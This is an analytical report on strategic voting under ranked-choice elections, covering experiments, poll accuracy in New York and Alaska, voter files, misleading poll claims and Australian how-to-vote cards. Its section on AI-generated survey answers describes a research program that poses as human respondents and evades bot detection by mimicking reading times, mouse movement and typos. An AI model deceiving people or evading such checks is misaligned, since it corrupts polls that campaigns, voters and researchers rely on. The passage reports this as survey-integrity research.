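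In an online experiment, Tal, Meir and Gal asked 595 people to vote in up to 20 plurality elections with three candidates. Before each vote, participants saw a poll that gave an imprecise forecast of the result. They earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing if their last choice won. Under these rules, voting for the second choice could pay only if the favourite was last in the poll.

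In *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2018) used these votes to test models of how people decide. They describe three types of voter in the data:

- About 10 to 15 per cent always voted for their favourite.
- About 40 per cent often switched to their second choice when their favourite was last, and otherwise voted truthfully.
- About 50 per cent did the same but also tended to vote for their second choice whenever it led the poll, even when this could not earn them more.

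The third group is the largest, and its members were partly following the leader. Dellis and Kröger's participants did something similar when they ranked B first in the election that B was winning. A campaign whose candidate leads the polls might therefore gain some votes by publicising those polls, although people may be more willing to follow a leader for five cents than in an election they care about.

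The model that best predicted individual votes multiplies the value of each candidate to the voter by how attainable a win looks:

Score = (value of the candidate)^α × (attainability)^(2 − α)

Attainability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (share in the poll − 1/number of candidates)))

The weight α runs from 0, for a voter who always follows the leader, to 2, for one who always votes truthfully. A voter with a larger β reacts more sharply to small differences in the poll. In an example by Fairstein and colleagues, a voter values five candidates at 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, and a poll gives them 25, 70, 20, 100 and 80 votes. With α at 1.8 and β at 10, the voter stays with the first choice. If β rises to 30, the voter switches to the second choice. With α at 0.2, the voter backs the fourth choice, who leads the poll.

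The second-best model assumed that voters consider only the few leading candidates and choose the one they like most, as the voters in Reijngoud and Endriss's simulations did. The models that predicted worst assumed that voters consider every result close to the poll and then choose much like the cautious voter in the theory of safe false ballots. In this experiment, that theory poorly predicted who would cast a false vote.

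### When real voters get information about the parties

The laboratory studies show that people respond to polls when they have been assigned preferences. André Blais and four colleagues tested whether people with their own political preferences respond too. Their randomised experiment, reported in a chapter of *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting*, edited by Stephenson, Aldrich and Blais (2018), found that objective information about the standing of parties and candidates had no effect on how likely people were to vote strategically.

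They suggest that strategic voting may be rare in general because many people strongly prefer one party and do not care which of the others wins. Some overestimate their own party's chances, and earlier research found that some people do not use information about party support effectively.

The number of people with a reason to respond may also have been small. In the 1988 Canadian election, about 6 per cent of all voters cast a strategic ballot. They made up 28 per cent of those who had a reason to consider it, which implies that only about one voter in five had such a reason. If information raised strategic voting among these voters by ten percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only about two points, which a small experiment could easily miss. A campaign would have the same difficulty unless it could identify those voters and contact them directly.

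### Charity elections at Texas A&M

Only one experiment in this group gave poll information to people voting under IRV on something they cared about, and it used charities instead of politicians. In September and October 2024, Liu (2024, *Vote to Give*) invited undergraduates at Texas A&M University to vote in five weekly contests, each of which gave $500 to the winning charity. Liu randomly assigned the 1,963 students who took part in at least one contest to plurality voting, IRV, or a ballot that looked like IRV but counted only first choices.

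In the first four rounds, three charities competed and voters saw no polls. Some contests recreated the divided majority by setting two charities with similar political appeal against one with the opposite appeal. In the third round, the environmental charity Cool Earth won under plurality because supporters of veterans' charities split their votes between Disabled American Veterans and Homes for Our Troops. Under IRV, Disabled American Veterans won without voters needing a poll to coordinate, because most supporters of Homes for Our Troops had ranked it second.

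Before the contests, Liu surveyed 426 other students about their views of the charities and used the answers to simulate the elections. The simulations predicted 11 of 12 winners. In a practice IRV election at the end of the survey, about 90 per cent of votes matched the preferences the students had already stated. Sincere rankings were far more common than in the Canadian laboratory, but these students knew nothing about how anyone else would vote and had no assigned payoff to maximise.

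The fifth round tested the effect of a poll on votes for five charities. Half of the voters under each rule saw a table showing how popular each charity had been in the earlier survey. The distribution of votes did not differ significantly between those who saw the table and those who did not, but average support for one charity, Friends of Animals, did differ (p = 0.0468). Liu interpreted the results as evidence that plurality leads to more strategic voting.

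This is weak evidence. With five independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is about 23 per cent. The sample was also much smaller than planned. Liu's registered plan, *Expressive Voting and the Effect of Voting Rules* (2023), called for 1,562 people in each group, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 55 per cent. Only 423 people voted in the fifth round, or about 100 in each group if they divided evenly between two rules and two levels of information. With groups that small, the difference would have to be about 20 points to be as easy to detect. The result rules out a very large response to the poll, but not a smaller one that could decide a close election.

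### What carries over to public elections

Voters have more reason to think strategically in the laboratory than in a public election. Dellis and Kröger chose only situations in which one ballot could change the result, while in a large electorate the chance of that is tiny. Their participants also had no reason to be loyal to a favourite, because the candidates were only colours on a screen. Real voters may be loyal to a candidate or dislike giving a false ranking. Even in the laboratory, participants who found lying more acceptable cast fewer sincere ballots under IRV when a sincere ballot was not their best choice.

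Other features of the experiment could make strategic voting look harder than it is in practice. With four voters, ties are common, so participants had to consider random tie-breaks, which almost never happen in a large election. They also had to rank every candidate and work alone. A Palin supporter in Alaska who was considering a compromise had a simpler problem and could have discussed it with other people. But that voter would have had only polls to rely on, and Dellis and Kröger left the effect of uncertainty about other voters for later research.

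The samples are also limited to people who sign up for experiments, either students at one American university or online participants playing for a few cents. Differences in education matter because a graduate degree was one of the few things that helped participants under IRV.

It is also unclear how many voters would look for poll information themselves. In a survey experiment with a nationally diverse sample of American adults, Ntounias (2022) found that those with a ranked ballot did not change how they searched for information about the candidates. If voters do not look for more information when they have more candidates to rank, publishing a campaign's polls will not by itself remove its advantage.

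No experiment seems to have tested the situation that matters most for a campaign, in which an adviser who knows more than the voters tells them how to rank. In every experiment described above, participants received information and had to work out for themselves what to do, whereas an adviser could do the calculation for them. In Dellis and Kröger's IRV elections, perfect advice would have raised the average participant's earnings by $2.73 per election, or about 12 per cent. Participants might not have followed it, however, since more than a third of those who found the best ballot by themselves dropped it after one election.

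An experiment on whether campaigns can exploit voters would need an adviser with a stake in the result. In some elections the adviser's interests would match the voters', as when Right's supporters try a pushover to elect Right. In others they would conflict, as when Centre's campaign tells Left's supporters that Left cannot win. Comparing the two kinds of election would show how many people follow good advice and how many can recognise bad advice. For a pushover, the adviser would also have to persuade enough people but not too many, which an experiment with one human voter in each group cannot test.

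## What polls and voter databases tell campaigns, and what voters are told

Good ranking advice requires a good forecast of the count, and a campaign's forecast usually starts with a poll. In Case B, Right has 40 per cent of first choices, Centre 31 and Left 29. If Right's campaign polled a random sample of 800 voters, it would expect 248 to name Centre and 232 to name Left, so its forecast of who drops out first would depend on a difference of 16 people.

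### How often a poll puts the trailing candidates in the right order

Chance alone can reverse a lead that small. For two candidates with shares p and q in a random sample of n voters, the typical size of the chance error in the gap between them is:

Standard error of the gap = √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n)

With shares of 0.31 and 0.29 and 800 respondents, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, which is larger than the 2-point gap. A poll of this size would put Centre ahead of Left about 77 per cent of the time. The campaign would need about 4,000 respondents to get the order right 95 per cent of the time, assuming chance is the only source of error.

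Real polls have other errors too. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) reports that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues analysed thousands of polls and found that they vary more than random sampling implies, and that polls of the same election tend to err in the same direction. If the real error is twice the sampling error, as research cited by Deshpande and colleagues suggests, the 800-person poll puts Centre and Left in the right order only about 64 per cent of the time. More interviews would reduce the chance error but not a bias that every poll of the election shares.

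Undecided voters are one source of that bias, and *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) measures their contribution separately in American presidential polls. Undecided voters are rarely a random sample of the electorate. In a September 2026 poll of Alaska's race for governor, 18 per cent were undecided, and they had voted for Donald Trump by a wide margin (Stone, 2026, *Poll shows Democrat with lead in Alaska governor's race*).

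A poll of a ranked race can have to predict several close eliminations in a row. If three eliminations are each as close as the one in Case B, and the errors are independent, an 800-person poll gets all three right about 45 per cent of the time. If the error is twice as large, that falls to about 26 per cent. Lee Miringoff, the director of the Marist Poll, said of New York's first ranked primary for mayor that "each round is another survey estimate" and adds uncertainty (2021).

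The final round is no harder to poll than an ordinary two-candidate race, because nearly every respondent has ranked one of the two finalists. Predicting who the finalists will be is harder.

Transfers from minor candidates are also hard to measure. In September 2022, the Republican firm Fabrizio Ward and the Democratic firm Impact Research polled 1,050 likely voters on Alaska's Senate race for AARP, a group that represents older Americans. Only about 20 of them ranked Buzz Kelley first, and 29 per cent of his support passed to Kelly Tshibaka and none to Lisa Murkowski. In the actual count, Tshibaka received 37 per cent of Kelley's ballots and Murkowski 19 per cent.

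These errors matter more for a pushover than for a compromise. Suppose that Right's campaign in Case B asks 800 people for complete rankings, works out the safe window from their answers, and persuades exactly the number of supporters in the middle of that window to put Left first. The true window runs from 2 to 4 per cent of the electorate. The campaign's number would fall inside it about 41 per cent of the time. It would be too small about 30 per cent of the time, and large enough to elect Left about as often. If the polling error were twice as large, the plan would succeed about 21 per cent of the time.

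For the compromise in Case A, the poll mainly has to show that Right would beat Left, which Right does by 52 to 48. An 800-person poll would show Right ahead about 87 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if its error were twice as large.

### The polling record in New York and Alaska

Pollsters have simulated the rounds of enough ranked elections to allow a rough check of their accuracy. The table compares a late poll in each of eight races with the count. The last two margins in the right-hand column come from unofficial tallies, because in those races a candidate won a majority of first choices and officials did not need to count transfers.

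| Race | Last two candidates in the poll | Last two candidates in the count |
|---|---|---|
| New York mayoral primary, 2021 | Adams beats Garcia by 4 points | Adams beat Garcia by 1 |
| New York mayoral primary, 2025 | Mamdani beats Cuomo by 4 | Mamdani beat Cuomo by 13 |
| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | Begich beats Peltola by 10 | Peltola beat Palin by 3 |
| Alaska, US House, November 2022 | Peltola beats Palin by 14 | Peltola beat Palin by 10 |
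| Alaska, US Senate, November 2022 | Murkowski beats Tshibaka by 12 | Murkowski beat Tshibaka by 7 |
| Alaska, US House, 2026 | Begich beats Hill by 2 | Begich beat Hill by 3 |
| Alaska, US Senate, 2026 | Peltola beats Sullivan by 2 | Peltola would have beaten Sullivan by 4 |
| Alaska, governor, 2026 | Kreiss-Tomkins beats Wilson by 8 | Kreiss-Tomkins would have beaten Wilson by 15 |

The poll had the right winner and final pair in seven of the eight races. This result overstates how accurate polls are, because in most of them two candidates were so far ahead that the final pair was obvious.

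New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary was a harder test. RCVis' *New York City DEM Mayor Citywide* (2021) shows the official count round by round. Eric Adams had 30.7 per cent of first choices, Maya Wiley about 21.4 and Kathryn Garcia 19.6. Garcia overtook Wiley after Andrew Yang was eliminated, then lost narrowly to Adams. The Marist Poll had surveyed 876 likely voters in early June, and its simulated count eliminated candidates in the same order as the official one, according to RCVis' *NYC Mayoral Primary, WNBC/Telemundo 47/POLITICO/Marist Poll* (2021).

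In the simulation by Emerson College Polling, Wiley likewise held second place until Yang's supporters were redistributed, when Garcia passed her by 0.8 points. The pollster got the sequence right, but a lead that small in a poll predicts who will finish ahead little better than chance.

Polls predicted head-to-head contests better than the order in which candidates finished. Data for Progress' *DFP's Final NYC Polling* gave first-choice shares of 26 per cent for Adams, 21 for Wiley and 18 for Garcia. The firm also simulated a final round between Adams and Wiley, which Adams won by 56 to 44. That round never took place, but according to the firm's *DFP NYC Ranked-Choice Voting Retrospective* (2021), Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* later calculated from the ballot records that Adams would have won it by 54.9 to 45.1.

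Polls of the 2025 primary had a different problem, because opinion moved quickly. *NYC Mayoral Poll* (Griffiths, 2025) reported a May Marist poll in which Andrew Cuomo passed 50 per cent in the fifth round. Emerson College Polling's *Mamdani's support increased from 1% to 23% from February to May* showed Cuomo beating Zohran Mamdani by 54 to 46 after ten rounds. Emerson's last survey before the vote had Cuomo ahead on first choices, by 35 to 32, but Mamdani winning the simulated final round by 52 to 48. Newsday noted that this was the first independent poll to show Mamdani winning. In the primary itself, Mamdani led on first choices by about eight points. A Mamdani supporter who followed the polls before Emerson's last survey would have expected him to lose.

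### What Alaskans could have known in August 2022

Alaska's special election for the US House is the only race in the table where the poll had the wrong winner. It is also one of the two known American elections where a compromise would have changed the result. The polling firm Alaska Survey Research interviewed 1,219 likely voters in late July. Mary Peltola had 41 per cent, Nick Begich 30 and Sarah Palin 29, so Palin was eliminated and Begich beat Peltola 55 to 45 in the poll's final round. The firm also calculated the other possible final round, in which Peltola beat Palin 51 to 49.

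In both pairings, the poll was within three points of each candidate's share on the real ballots. But it wrongly put Begich one point ahead of Palin, who finished 2.7 points ahead of him in the count.

A Palin supporter who read the full poll would therefore have known that Peltola would probably beat Palin but lose to Begich, which is what makes a compromise worthwhile. But the poll also made a compromise look unnecessary, because Begich seemed likely to reach the final round without one. A campaign could still have recommended it as a precaution, since an unnecessary compromise does little harm. To do so, Begich's campaign would have had to persuade Palin's supporters that his one-point lead meant very little, and few campaigns advertise how weak their own position is.

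Some polls got the order wrong again in the November election, when the same three candidates and a Libertarian ran. All six published polls that simulated the rounds had Peltola winning, but only four correctly had Begich dropping out before Palin. With the two polls of August's race and the 2021 Marist and Emerson simulations included, six out of ten polls had the right candidate finishing third. Second and third place were less than three points apart in all three counts. Six out of ten is close to the 64 per cent that doubled error would produce in Case B, but ten polls, several from the same firms, are too few to confirm that figure.

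Since then, Alaska's races have been easier to predict. In 2024, Begich and Peltola together won 95 per cent of first choices for the US House, and Begich won with 51.31 per cent in the preliminary ranked count announced by the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's office. In 2026, the Data for Progress poll in Political Wire's *Three Tight Races in Alaska* (2026) had Begich beating Bill Hill 51 to 49, and Begich won 51.35 to 48.65.

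Polls were less accurate about the margins in that year's other two statewide races. Towery's last survey had the Senate race tied both on first choices and in the final round, and he called Alaska probably the hardest state to poll (*InsiderAdvantage Final Alaska Survey*, 2026). Peltola won outright, with 50.1 per cent of first choices to Dan Sullivan's 45.8 (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). For governor, an Alaska Survey Research poll had Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins eight points ahead of Bernadette Wilson (Political Wire, *Kreiss-Tomkins Leads in Alaska Governor’s Race*, 2026). Huang calculated from the ballot records that the final round would have been 57.4 to 42.6 (*Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, 2026).

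### What a voter file holds

A poll estimates how many people hold a view, and a voter file helps a campaign guess which people do. In the United States, the core of a voter file is the public list of registered voters, which usually gives each person's name, address and the elections they voted in. Some states also record party registration. The file doesn't show how anyone voted, because the ballot is secret. Commercial vendors add telephone numbers, consumer data and estimates of each person's politics.

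To produce those estimates, or preference scores, the vendor or campaign interviews several thousand people on the list and asks whom they support. A statistical model then finds which items in the file, such as age, neighbourhood and party registration, go with each answer, and gives every voter on the list a probability of supporting the candidate. If the model works, about 70 out of 100 people with a score of 70 are supporters, but the campaign can't tell which ones.

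Eitan Hersh argued in *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) that campaigns see voters mainly through public records, so what they know depends on what each state collects, and that consumer data add much less than vendors suggest. In 2018, the Pew Research Center compared five commercial voter files with its survey panelists' own answers. On average, the files listed the correct party leaning for about two-thirds of panelists. Party leaning is difficult to model in Alaska, because more than half of the state's voters register without a party.

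This accuracy is good enough for reminding people to vote, where a wasted message does little harm, but not for a pushover. If Right's campaign asked 10,000 people with an average score of 70 to put Left first, about 3,000 of them would not be Right's supporters, and some of those 3,000 would probably tell a rival campaign or a reporter.

To encourage a compromise, Centre's campaign would also want to find Left's supporters who prefer Centre to Right. Ordinary scores don't show this, so the campaign needs a score for second choices. It could build one by asking for rankings in its survey, but in a survey of 3,000 people, the model would have only 90 supporters to learn from for a candidate with 3 per cent support. There seems to be no published test of how well such scores predict second choices.

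### What published ballots add

Alaska now publishes its cast vote records quickly. On election night in 2026, the state released records of about 203,000 ballots (Huang 2026, *Preliminary ranked choice voting results in Alaska’s 2026 elections*). Alaska Public Media used ballot data to preview the ranked results the day before the official count (Stone 2026, *Where does ranked choice voting leave Peltola and other candidates?*).

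Early ballot records can mislead. The first release left out about 12,000 ballots whose first choices officials had already reported. Sullivan led Peltola in those records but trailed her in the reported totals. Once the count was complete, Huang's unofficial tallies nearly matched the official results.

The records are most useful to campaigns for learning how votes transfer. In the 2026 House race, 45 per cent of the ballots that ranked the Democrat Eric Hafner first passed to Hill, an independent, and 6 per cent to Begich. A poll would reach few supporters of the Libertarian Jim McDermott, but the records show that his ballots split more evenly, with 34 per cent going to Hill and 29 per cent to Begich.

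But the records describe the last election, and transfers can change within weeks. Begich came third behind Peltola and Palin in both August and November 2022, so the two elections can be compared directly. The table also includes the AARP poll from September.

| Where Begich's ballots went | To Palin | To Peltola | To neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| August count | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| September poll | 56% | 14% | 30% |
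| November count | 67% | 12% | 22% |

A campaign that used August's ballots to forecast November would have overestimated Peltola's share by 17 points. The poll was closer, but it underestimated Palin's share by 11 points. Begich's supporters may have changed their minds after seeing Peltola win, or some of those who liked Peltola may have made her their first choice, leaving Begich with a more Republican group. The ballots are anonymous, so nobody can trace voters from one election to the next to tell these explanations apart.

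### Private polls and voters' own judgement

Outsiders see private polls only when somebody releases or leaks them, so their average quality is unknown. Private polls have the same sampling error as public polls and draw on the same people, many of whom refuse to answer. A campaign's advantage is that it can test every possible final round and repeat the survey often. In a well-polled race, the public can see much of the same information. For example, Race to the WH's *NYC 2025 Mayor Race Primary Polling* used half a dozen polls to estimate where Brad Lander's supporters would go when he dropped out.

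Voters are fairly good at judging who will win. Andreas Graefe found in 2014 that when surveys asked Americans who would win the presidential election, the majority usually named the right candidate. But strategic ranking requires judging who will finish third and who would win a final round that may never happen. No survey seems to have tested how well voters in a ranked election can judge these things.

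### Selective poll claims

A campaign can mislead people with genuine polls by publishing only the most favourable ones. Suppose two candidates are exactly tied and one campaign runs five honest polls of 800 people each. On average, the most favourable of the five will show that campaign about four points ahead. Race to the WH allows for this selective publishing by giving campaigns' internal polls less weight in its average.

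Alaska's 2022 Senate race may be an example. In March, the Republican firm Cygnal polled 500 likely voters for Tshibaka's campaign and found her beating Murkowski by 51 to 49 in the final round. In April, Alaska Survey Research found Murkowski ahead by 55 to 45 in a two-way contest, and she won in November by 53.7 to 46.3. The polls may have differed because of chance or different methods, and opinion may have moved before the vote. There is no evidence that the campaign held back less favourable results.

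A campaign in a ranked race has more poll results to choose from, since it can publish first choices, any round or any final pairing. *Alaska Gubernatorial Race* (Brown, 2026), a memo released in September 2026, reported a Cygnal poll of 502 likely voters. Kreiss-Tomkins, the only Democrat, had 44 per cent. Among the Republicans, Wilson had 24, Treg Taylor 9 and Dave Bronson 8. The memo described Wilson as the only Republican with "a realistic path to victory".

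First choices cannot establish that claim. They show that Wilson was likely to reach the final round, but a stronger candidate may place third in first choices, as Begich did in August 2022. To test the claim, Cygnal would have had to compare how each Republican did against Kreiss-Tomkins, but the memo reported no such comparison.

The memo also added up the three Republicans' shares and compared the total, 41 per cent, with Kreiss-Tomkins's 44. This assumes that Republican votes would all transfer to Wilson. In the election, the three Republicans together won nearly 49 per cent of first choices, yet Wilson would have had only 42.6 per cent in the final round. Huang found that about a third of those who ranked a Republican first ranked nobody second, and that about 7 per cent of Bronson's and Taylor's voters ranked Kreiss-Tomkins above Wilson.

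The claim may still have helped Wilson. Bronson supporters who believed it had a reason to rank Wilson first, although they would have lost nothing by ranking Bronson first and Wilson second. Bickerton (2026) reported in *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff* that Trump had accused Bronson and Taylor of dividing the Republican vote. That accusation is weaker when ballots are ranked.

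### Misleading charts and tactical-voting sites in Britain

The best-known disputes over poll claims come from British parliamentary elections, which use plurality voting. Parties there often print bar charts on leaflets to show that only they can beat the local favourite. In 2019, the Liberal Democrats published a chart showing their candidate second in North East Somerset, the seat of the Conservative Jacob Rees-Mogg. The figures came from a poll by the firm Survation that asked people to imagine a close local race between the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats, with no other party competitive. In the election, Labour finished second, about two points ahead of the Liberal Democrats.

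Tactical-voting websites, which advise people how to vote against a party they dislike, have caused similar arguments. In 2019, Best for Britain, a group opposed to Brexit, used a large national poll to recommend a candidate in each constituency. Labour supporters objected when it recommended Liberal Democrats in seats where Labour had come second at the previous election. Both sides had evidence, since Best for Britain used current polling and Labour supporters used the last result. Even a large national poll has few respondents in each of the 650 constituencies, so a statistical model's estimates for a close local race are uncertain.

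Under IRV, such a claim, like a false poll in Case A, would instead have to mislead Labour's supporters about the final round.

There seems to be no recorded case of a campaign in a ranked election using a false or distorted poll to make voters rank strategically. This absence is weak evidence that it never happens, since journalists would have trouble noticing a misleading claim about a final round, and a private message to a few thousand supporters might never become public.

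### AI-generated survey answers

Someone could also distort what both campaigns and voters believe by corrupting the poll. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI program that completes online surveys on its own. It gave coherent answers and evaded the checks researchers use to detect bots. According to 404 Media, the program imitates human reading times for the education level of the person it is pretending to be, moves the mouse like a human, and types its answers one key at a time, making and correcting mistakes.

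When an elimination is close, a few false answers would be enough to reverse the order of two candidates in a poll. In Case B's 800-person poll, Centre leads Left by 248 to 232, so 17 extra respondents naming Left would put Left ahead. A campaign could have a motive to add false answers, as Right's would in Case A, where Right gains if Left looks strong.

Researchers disagree about how common such answers are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and treats several different risks as one. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys, and another used to advise it. A study funded by Prolific found likely AI-written text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16 per cent of 400 responses from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots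 infiltrating online survey data?*. In an 800-person poll, 1 per cent is eight answers, too few to reverse the order in Case B, while 16 per cent is 128.

People cheat on surveys too. Research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who wanted the payment. Their answers are mostly careless, whereas a program could favour one candidate on every survey it completed.

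The risk of fake answers depends on how a pollster finds respondents. Anyone can try to join an online panel, so a fraudster can create many accounts. Cygnal's Alaska poll used phone calls and text messages, so a fraudster could have answered it only if Cygnal had contacted them. InsiderAdvantage combined text messages with a panel. There is no public evidence that a campaign has planted AI-generated answers in an election poll.

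### Rules on disclosing polls

No U.S. federal law requires a campaign to explain the method behind a poll it publishes. New York State requires a candidate or party that releases a poll to help or harm a candidate to tell election officials within 48 hours who paid for it, who carried it out and how. Elsewhere, disclosure depends mostly on professional codes. The American Association for Public Opinion Research asks pollsters to publish their sponsor, question wording, sample and weighting. Members of the British Polling Council must publish question wording and full tables for any poll that becomes public, including a private poll that the client releases. Readers can then check a chart like the one in North East Somerset.

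Rules like these help readers judge the results a campaign publishes, but not learn what it has kept to itself. Cygnal's memo gave its poll's dates, sample size, margin of error, interview methods and weighting. A Republican voter could have read all of that and still not known whether Bronson or Taylor would have done better than Wilson against Kreiss-Tomkins.

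## Whether voters follow ranking advice and targeted advertising

Even excellent polling helps a campaign only if voters follow its advice, and that depends on what it asks them to do. Supporters can rank an ally second with little risk to their favourite, because lower rankings don't count until the favourite has been eliminated. Ranking someone else above the favourite is riskier, because it takes a vote away from the candidate they most want to win. Australia's parties have publicly tested requests for lower rankings for decades, but hardly anyone has measured whether voters will move their favourite down.

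### How many Australians copy a card

Party volunteers outside Australian polling places hand out how-to-vote cards that suggest a number for each candidate. Bonham (2021) argues in *The Overrated Impact Of Party Preferencing Decisions* that parties print the cards mainly to prevent invalid ballots, since about 3 per cent of voters make numbering mistakes even with cards available.

In the Australian Election Study, a survey held after each federal election, the share of people who said they followed how-to-vote cards fell from 56 per cent in 1996 to 31 per cent in 2025 (Cameron, McAllister and Pietsch, *Trends in Australian Political Opinion*, 2025). Over much of the same period, the share who said a party or candidate had contacted them rose from 28 to 60 per cent, although the wording of that question changed.

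Ballots are better evidence of whether voters follow ranking advice than voters' own recollections. In Australian Senate elections, most voters number parties instead of individual candidates, in boxes above a line on the ballot paper. Bonham (2025), in *2025 Senate Notes Part Two*, counted how many of these ballots matched the how-to-vote card of the voter's first-choice party. Green, in *Vic22 election Hawthorn analysis of preferences*, did the same for a marginal Melbourne seat at the 2022 state election, where officials had typed every ballot into a computer. Hawthorn had eight candidates, so a voter with a settled first choice could order the other seven in 5,040 ways, and few would have matched a card by accident.

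| Party | Share of Senate ballots matching the card, mainland states, 2025 | Share of Hawthorn ballots matching the card in full, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal/Coalition | 25–31% | 53.9% |
| Labor | 16–20% | 29.6% |
| Greens | 8–13% | 15.9% |

Smaller parties have much less influence on how their voters rank candidates. Only 4.7 per cent of Animal Justice voters in Hawthorn copied their party's how-to-vote card, and Bonham found that two people in the Northern Territory and four in Tasmania copied Legalise Cannabis's card.

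These rates depend on both the share of supporters a campaign reaches and the share who comply, which are separate terms in the formula for coordinated ranking. At the 2022 Victorian election, more than half of Liberal voters followed the party's how-to-vote card where the party was staffing polling places, but only 29 per cent did in Preston, a contest between Labor and the Greens, according to Open Forum's *The preference game*. Many of Preston's Liberal voters probably never received a card, so the rate among those who did is likely higher than 29 per cent.

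### What happens when a party changes its advice

A ballot that matches a party's how-to-vote card doesn't show that the card influenced the voter, who may have agreed with it already. Cases where a party reversed its advice are more informative. Victoria's Liberals, for example, have changed their advice several times on whether to rank Labor or the Greens higher.

In the 2010 state election, the Liberals' how-to-vote card put Labor ahead of the Greens, and the share of Liberal preferences reaching the Greens fell from around three-quarters to around a third, according to The Poll Bludger's *Electorate*, a page on the federal seat of Melbourne. The Liberals did the same at the 2013 federal election, when 33.7 per cent of their preferences in Melbourne went to the Greens, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Virtual Tally Room* (2013). In November 2022, their card put the Greens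 ahead of Labor, and 79.5 per cent of Liberal voters in Hawthorn ranked the two parties in that order. Six months earlier, when the card had put Labor ahead, between 27 and 32 per cent of Liberal voters in three federal seats had ranked the Greens above Labor.

A difference of about 50 points is very large, but Green warns against comparing the seats directly. Hawthorn's Liberal candidate was certain to reach the final pair, so his supporters' lower rankings would never count. The party also campaigned harder there. The card also cannot explain everything. If 53.9 per cent of Liberal voters copied it exactly, about 56 per cent of the rest still put the Greens above Labor. Some may have followed part of the card or heard about the party's decision in the news.

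Liberal voters often have no strong view about which of two left-wing parties they dislike less, but ranking advice works less well when supporters do have a view. In a 2018 by-election in the Sydney seat of Wentworth, the independent Kerryn Phelps recommended ranking the Coalition above Labor. Bonham found that 58.5 per cent of voters who ranked Phelps above both still put Labor above the Coalition.

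All of these voters except those in Senate elections had to number all or nearly all of the candidates. New South Wales lets people stop after one, as American ranked elections do. *Ranked Choice Voting in Australia and America* (Reilly 2021) examined its 2015 state election. In the 21 seats where Labor's card advised marking only a first choice, 72 per cent of Labor voters did so, and the rate fell sharply where the card suggested further choices. Many people would have marked only one candidate without being told to, so the card's effect was smaller than 72 per cent.

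The Greens' ballots allow a better estimate. Among the party's voters, 31 per cent ranked Labor next and 53 per cent ranked no one else where the party's card recommended only a first choice. Labor's share was seven points higher, at 38 per cent, where the card recommended Labor, and 24 per cent where it recommended a third party. Reilly gives the same 24 and 38 per cent for Queensland's election that year, so one set of figures may be a mistake. Parties also tend to recommend an ally in close seats, where voters have more reason to rank one anyway, so the card may not account for the whole seven-point difference.

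A shift of a few points in transfers can matter, though not often. Bonham estimates that, between 1987 and 2019, changes in how minor parties' supporters ranked the major parties moved the national two-party result by 0.28 points per election on average, compared with 2.86 points for changes in the major parties' first-choice votes.

In 2025, critics blamed the Coalition's how-to-vote cards for two Senate wins by One Nation, a right-wing populist party. Bonham calculated that ballots copying the cards were worth at most 0.0115 of a quota in New South Wales, where One Nation won by 0.0243 of a quota. In Western Australia they were worth at most 0.0346 and the margin was 0.0362, so about 5 per cent more copying would have matched the margin. In the South Australian seat of Grey in 2016, a candidate needed 81.6 per cent of Labor's preferences and got 72.5 per cent after Labor made no recommendation.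 Bonham thinks she might have won with a Labor recommendation.

### Cross-endorsements in American elections

American candidates seldom hand out full rankings, but some endorse one another. Hutchinson and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Impact of Cross-Endorsements in Ranked Choice Voting Elections*, found formal cross-endorsements or joint campaigning in 29 of 440 contests since 2010. They wrote for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked voting. Their strongest evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, not experiments, and they accept that supporters might have ranked allied candidates together without any advice, because allies are often alike.

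In their Alaskan example, the share of Begich's votes that transferred to Palin rose from 50 per cent in August 2022 to 67 per cent in November. Palin discouraged her supporters from ranking anyone else before the August vote, but before the November vote she and Begich both urged Republicans to "rank the red". If August's ballots had transferred at November's rates, Palin would have won by about 95,000 to 82,000.

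The slogan may not explain the change. *The Information Landscape and Voters' Understanding of RCV in Alaska*, by Anthony, Manion and colleagues, quotes an *Anchorage Daily News* article from two days after the August vote that already described Republicans telling conservatives to "rank the red". Begich's supporters had therefore heard much of the message before the first election. Palin's supporters are a better test because her advice to them changed completely, yet the share of them who ranked a second choice rose by only four points.

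Bruce Poliquin, a Republican, ran for the same US House seat in Maine in 2018 and 2022. In 2022 he told supporters either to rank nobody else or to mark him in every column. FairVote's *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots* reports that the share of his supporters who ranked him repeatedly and nobody else rose by 23 points. Marking one candidate several times has no effect on the count, however, and the share of all voters who supported Poliquin alone barely changed, from 30 per cent to 29. He changed how people who ranked nobody else filled in their ballots, but he did not persuade more people to rank only him.

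New York's 2021 mayoral primary comes closest to a measured change in transfers. Andrew Yang campaigned with Kathryn Garcia on the last weekend and asked his supporters to rank her second. Polling from the day their joint campaign began showed 34 per cent of Yang's ballots going to Garcia and 47 per cent to Eric Adams. In the count, 45 per cent went to Garcia and 39 per cent to Adams.

The poll is a weak baseline. If it interviewed 900 people and 15 per cent of them backed Yang when he dropped out, it included about 135 of his supporters, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. The shares that Hutchinson and Fitzgerald report for the count, including 18 per cent for Wiley, also add up to 102 per cent. The effect could be 11 points, but it could also be half that.

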